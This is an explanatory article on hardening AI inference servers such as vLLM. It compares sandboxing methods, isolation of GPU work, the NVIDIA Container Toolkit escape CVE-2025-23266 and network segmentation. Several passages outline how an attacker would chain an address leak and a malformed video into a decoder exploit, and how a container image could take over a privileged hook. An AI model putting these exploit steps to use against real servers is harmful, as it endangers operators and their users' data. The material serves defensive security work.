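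Narayan and colleagues built a sandbox for Firefox's media libraries and measured the delay for each call into a library. An ordinary call took 0.02 microseconds. A call to a library in another process took 7.4 microseconds with a standard way of waiting for the answer, or 0.47 microseconds if the waiting process checked for it continuously, which occupies a processor core.

These delays matter in a browser because it decodes pictures row by row as they arrive. If decoding one picture took a thousand calls, the slower method would add 7.4 milliseconds. An inference server that already has the whole file can send it in one call and wait for all the frames, so the delay would be negligible.

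Returning the frames would take longer. If a model processes 32 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, the frames total about 88 megabytes and take roughly nine milliseconds to copy at 10 gigabytes per second. People commonly wait seconds for a language model's answer, so few would notice the delay.

### WebAssembly inside one process

Separate processes are less practical for small libraries that constantly exchange data with a program. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) says that nobody would seriously consider giving an XML parser its own process. The developer would have to reorganise the code around that process, and each extra process takes memory.

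Firefox isolates such libraries with RLBox, a tool that Narayan and colleagues developed. Mozilla's build system translates a C or C++ library into *WebAssembly*, a compact format for programs that browsers can run safely, and then back into native code. The translation restricts the library to its own region of memory and prevents it from jumping to unexpected places in the rest of the program. A decoder can still write past the end of one of its buffers, but the damage stays in the library's own memory region.

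Firefox 95 and 96 used this method for five components, including parsers for fonts, XML and the Ogg media format. Mozilla expects that even an unknown flaw in one of them would pose no threat to Firefox, "assuming we did it right". It pays researchers who find a way out of the sandbox even if they haven't found a flaw in the library.

The program that uses the library also has to change, because the library's output can no longer be trusted. If a decoder returns a false picture size and the program uses it without checking, the program may make its own memory error. RLBox marks every value from the sandbox as untrusted, and the program won't compile until a developer adds the necessary checks. Narayan and colleagues needed a little over two days per library on average, and found writing these checks the hardest part.

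The speed measurements for media libraries come from an earlier version of RLBox, which used Google's Native Client instead of WebAssembly. Most JPEG pictures took 23% to 32% longer to decode with Native Client and up to 41% longer in a separate process. Highly compressed pictures took about 80% and 140% longer, respectively, but the added time was under 1.5 milliseconds. 4K video played at its normal frame rate with both methods, though an inference server might still process fewer videos per hour than before.

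WebAssembly itself was slower, adding 85% to the running time of the one library the researchers tested with it, a font library. They attributed this mainly to immature compilers. Mozilla says that some components don't suit the method because they share too much memory with the rest of the program or can't tolerate the delay. A heavily optimised video decoder may well be one of them, and Firefox instead runs its audio and video codecs in a locked-down process.

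### gVisor and small virtual machines

A seccomp filter limits which system calls reach the Linux kernel, but the permitted calls can still exploit flaws in the kernel. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds a layer between the container and the kernel. It is a partial replacement for the Linux kernel, written in Go, that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself. An attacker inside the container would usually have to break gVisor before attacking the kernel.

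A *virtual machine* gives the software its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machine, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach the host. Small virtual machines leave out most of the devices that a full one imitates, so they start faster and expose less code to attack.

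| Method | What it contains | What it still shares | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with a system-call filter | Memory, files and network access | The Linux kernel, through permitted calls | 0.47 to 7.4 microseconds per call; about 2.4 MB of memory |
| RLBox | Memory errors within one library | The process, and every answer the program accepts | 0.22 microseconds per call and about 1.6 MB with Native Client |
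| gVisor | Most system calls from a container | The host kernel, through fewer calls | Extra time for system calls and file access |
| Small virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hypervisor and the hardware | Start-up time and memory for another kernel |

Narayan and colleagues did not test gVisor or virtual machines, so the last two rows give only the source of the overhead. A decoder spends most of its time on arithmetic and makes few system calls, which should suit gVisor. An operator could start a virtual machine in advance and reuse it for many users' videos, but an attacker who takes over the decoder can then access later videos. To prevent this, Narayan and colleagues created a new sandbox for each video, which took one or two milliseconds each time.

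### The vLLM attack against an isolated decoder

Suppose vLLM ran OpenCV and FFmpeg in a separate process with a strict filter, no network access and no credentials. The server would still download each video and pass its bytes to the decoder. The results below are inferences from OSV's description of the attack, not from a test.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Send an invalid image and get a memory address | Succeeds, but the address belongs to the API server |
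| Make the server download a malformed video | Succeeds |
| Write past the end of the colour buffer | Succeeds, inside the decoder's process |
| Redirect the decoder to chosen code | Much harder without an address from its own process |
| Run an operating-system command | Fails, because the filter forbids starting programs |
| Read passwords, weights or other users' requests | Fails, because the process has no access to them |

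The leaked address becomes useless to an attacker only if the decoder starts as a new program with its own random memory layout. Linux can also create a process by *forking*, which copies an existing one. A forked decoder would have the same layout as the API server, so the address would still help the attacker. The decoder would also start with a copy of the server's memory, including any passwords in it.

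Fast restarts could also help an attacker. An attacker without the leaked address would need about 7,600 years of guessing if each wrong guess forced a one-minute restart of the whole server. That would fall to about 15 months if only a small decoder process restarted, quickly enough to allow 100 guesses a second. The server should therefore stop accepting videos from a user whose files keep crashing the decoder.

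An attacker who did take over the decoder could use its processor time and choose the frames it returns. Choosing the frames gains little when the video is the attacker's own, since they could have sent those pictures anyway. The API server is a more valuable target. It should check that

width × height × 3 × number of frames = length of the reply

before it reserves memory or passes the frames to the model, with an upper limit on each number. If the two processes share memory, the server should copy these numbers before checking them. Narayan and colleagues warn that a compromised library could otherwise change a number after the check and before the program uses it.

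The attacker could also look for a kernel flaw that is reachable through the permitted system calls. Mozilla reports that attackers routinely combine a browser flaw with a second flaw that lets them escape the browser's sandbox. Isolation would therefore have made the vLLM attack longer and harder, and a virtual machine would have made it harder than a filter would. None of these methods stops a user from overloading the decoder with enormous files, so separate limits on size and time are needed. vLLM's *v0.29.0* release notes include one such limit, which rejects oversized media before the server finishes downloading it.

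### Why GPU work is harder to isolate

Decoding can run without access to the GPU, but the model needs that access. A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU sends its requests to a driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel. On an ordinary container host, every container with GPU access uses the same driver, so a flaw in it could affect all of them. A seccomp filter can allow or block the system call that carries these requests, but it can't follow pointers to inspect the data. gVisor can support NVIDIA GPUs by forwarding requests to the host's driver, but this leaves the driver exposed.

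An operator can give a virtual machine a whole GPU and run the driver inside that virtual machine. This protects the host's kernel better, but the operator can't easily share an expensive GPU that is sometimes idle. Sharing also carries a risk that one program may leave data in the GPU's memory that the next program can read.

A sandbox around a GPU worker does not separate its users from one another. Inference servers process many people's requests together because it is much faster, so one process holds the model and everyone's intermediate results. An attacker who takes over that process has the data that most needs protection without having to escape the sandbox.

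Speed is also a reason to move decoding to the GPU. vLLM has an option to decode video on the GPU and keep the frames there, which avoids copying them back and forth. Such a decoder needs access to the GPU driver, which the isolated process described above would not have.

Even starting a separate process can be a problem. *Support Audio Extraction from MP4 Video for Nemotron Nano VL* (askliar, 2026) added code to vLLM that extracts a video's audio inside the existing process. Its description calls avoiding subprocesses "critical" for workers that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, probably because a forked copy of such a worker can't use the GPU reliably. Starting the decoder from a process that doesn't use CUDA would avoid the problem, but developers have to plan for that.

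NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads inference over several machines, can prepare media on a separate worker. But NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* guide says that this worker handled only images when Dynamo ran vLLM. Videos still went to the worker that ran the first stage of the model. Operators who set up the separate worker could easily assume that it decoded videos too.

### A flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit

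Containers normally need help from the host to use a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides it by running small programs called *hooks* while a container starts. These hooks need high privileges because they change how the container connects to the host's drivers. In 2025, researchers at Wiz found that a malicious container could take over a hook and gain full control of the host.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to environment variables, which a container image can set for the programs inside it. NVIDIA's toolkit used a type of hook that, under the general standard for containers, also receives the image's variables unless somebody configures it not to. Some variables change how Linux starts a program, so an image's author could make the privileged hook run their code. NVIDIA's developers had inherited the hook's behaviour from the container standard, and the variables'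 effect from a much older feature of Linux. The two became dangerous here only when a program with control over the host accepted settings from an untrusted image.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.0, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* page rates it "Important" instead of "Critical" because an attacker must first meet certain conditions. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) states that the attacker must already be able to run low-privileged code on the system. Both ratings are reasonable because the risk depends on the operator. It is limited for a company that runs only its own images, but a cloud service that rents out shared GPUs lets every customer supply an image, so any customer could have used the flaw to reach the others' models and data.

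Wiz demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Sources disagree about whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters, is affected. Wiz lists it as affected, but TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* lists it as fixed. TechRepublic is probably right, because Wiz's own instructions for adding the fixed toolkit apply to Operator versions before 25.3.1. Administrators can settle the question by checking which toolkit version they have.

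People who couldn't upgrade could turn the hook off. The AI edition of Red Hat's operating system was never at risk because it didn't use the hook.

Wiz had found a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, in the same toolkit a year earlier. It concludes that containers are not a strong barrier and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, but two full escapes from one widely used component support its advice. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an escape of this kind reaches only that customer's virtual machine.

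### Removing the decoder

Removing a component that nobody needs is better than isolating it, because isolation has to hold against an attacker who controls the component. For example, a server that runs only text models does not need a video decoder.

The Unstructured project took this approach when it replaced three standard OpenCV packages with its own build that leaves out FFmpeg. Its developers checked that their tool could still recognise text in a real document. But when they made the change, they had not yet ticked the checklist item for a container scan to confirm that the FFmpeg vulnerabilities were gone. The build still includes OpenCV's own image decoders, and the project now has to build new OpenCV packages itself whenever one of those decoders needs a fix.

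vLLM's developers have a harder decision because some of their users do want video. rdwj's proposal to vLLM (2026) to make OpenCV optional was still open in late May. The v0.29.0 release notes, published by early September, don't mention such a change, though an earlier release could have included it.

That version did remove PyAV, one of vLLM's other video decoders, with instructions to use OpenCV or TorchCodec instead. TorchCodec uses the system's installed copy of FFmpeg, so an operator who switched to it on Debian 12 would get FFmpeg fixes through ordinary system updates, without waiting for OpenCV's packagers.

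Other software may rely on a component that seems unnecessary. Before vLLM 0.25.1, a server with TorchCodec installed could fail to start if the system had no FFmpeg, even when nobody was using TorchCodec. An operator who had removed FFmpeg for safety would have had to reinstall it or work around the error. Red Hat had to add FFmpeg to its OpenCV build when vLLM began using OpenCV for video, according to Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*.

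NVIDIA's Dynamo images are a compromise between removing every decoder and including them all. According to the *Additional Media Decoders* guide, their built-in FFmpeg supports only the VP8 and VP9 video formats. The GPU's decoding hardware handles H.264 and H.265, the most common formats for phone videos. Such a build has no JPEG2000 decoder for a malformed video to reach. Decoding in hardware also avoids FFmpeg's H.264 code, but the container needs extra access to the GPU driver.

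Operators who need other formats have to install a package themselves, and NVIDIA warns that its scan of the original image doesn't cover packages added later. For video in vLLM, the guide allows opencv-python-headless 4.13.0.92 or later, and a user reported finding FFmpeg 5.1.6 in 4.13.0.92. The installer would normally choose a newer release if one was available, but an operator who pinned the lowest version NVIDIA had tested might bring back the JPEG2000 flaw that the smaller image had avoided.

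### Dividing the network

*Network segmentation* means dividing a network into parts and allowing only necessary connections between them. For example, an operator can put GPU workers in a segment that accepts connections only from the API servers, and keep databases and administrative tools elsewhere. Outsiders then can't send pickles to a messaging socket or jobs to Ray, even if the software never checks who is connecting. This restores the private network that the designers of those interfaces assumed.

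Rules for outgoing connections matter as much. An API server that fetches users' pictures has to reach some outside addresses, but it rarely needs to connect to internal databases or to the cloud metadata service that issues credentials. The operator can also move downloading to a small separate program that never decodes files, and run the decoder without network access. An attacker who took over the decoder would then have no direct way to send stolen data out.

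Segmentation doesn't stop attacks that use permitted connections. The malformed video reached vLLM through its public interface, and a firewall that blocked that interface would also have blocked every legitimate user. An attacker who controls the API server can extract data through responses to their own requests, which look like normal traffic. They can also connect to whatever the server is allowed to reach, including the GPU workers and their unprotected sockets.

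Some attacks need no connection from outside. Wiz notes that a host with the vulnerable container toolkit was at risk even without internet access, because the malicious code arrived in an image the operator chose to run. A model file containing a harmful pickle gets past the firewall the same way. Blocking outgoing connections might prevent its code from sending passwords to the attacker, but not from deleting files or altering other models on the same machine.

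Network rules also become outdated as a system changes. When a team adds a machine or splits a model across two hosts, it has to open new ports, and a broad rule is quicker to write than a precise one. A segment that began with four GPU workers can gradually come to include a test server, a dashboard and a developer's notebook, each of which can reach every unprotected socket on the segment.
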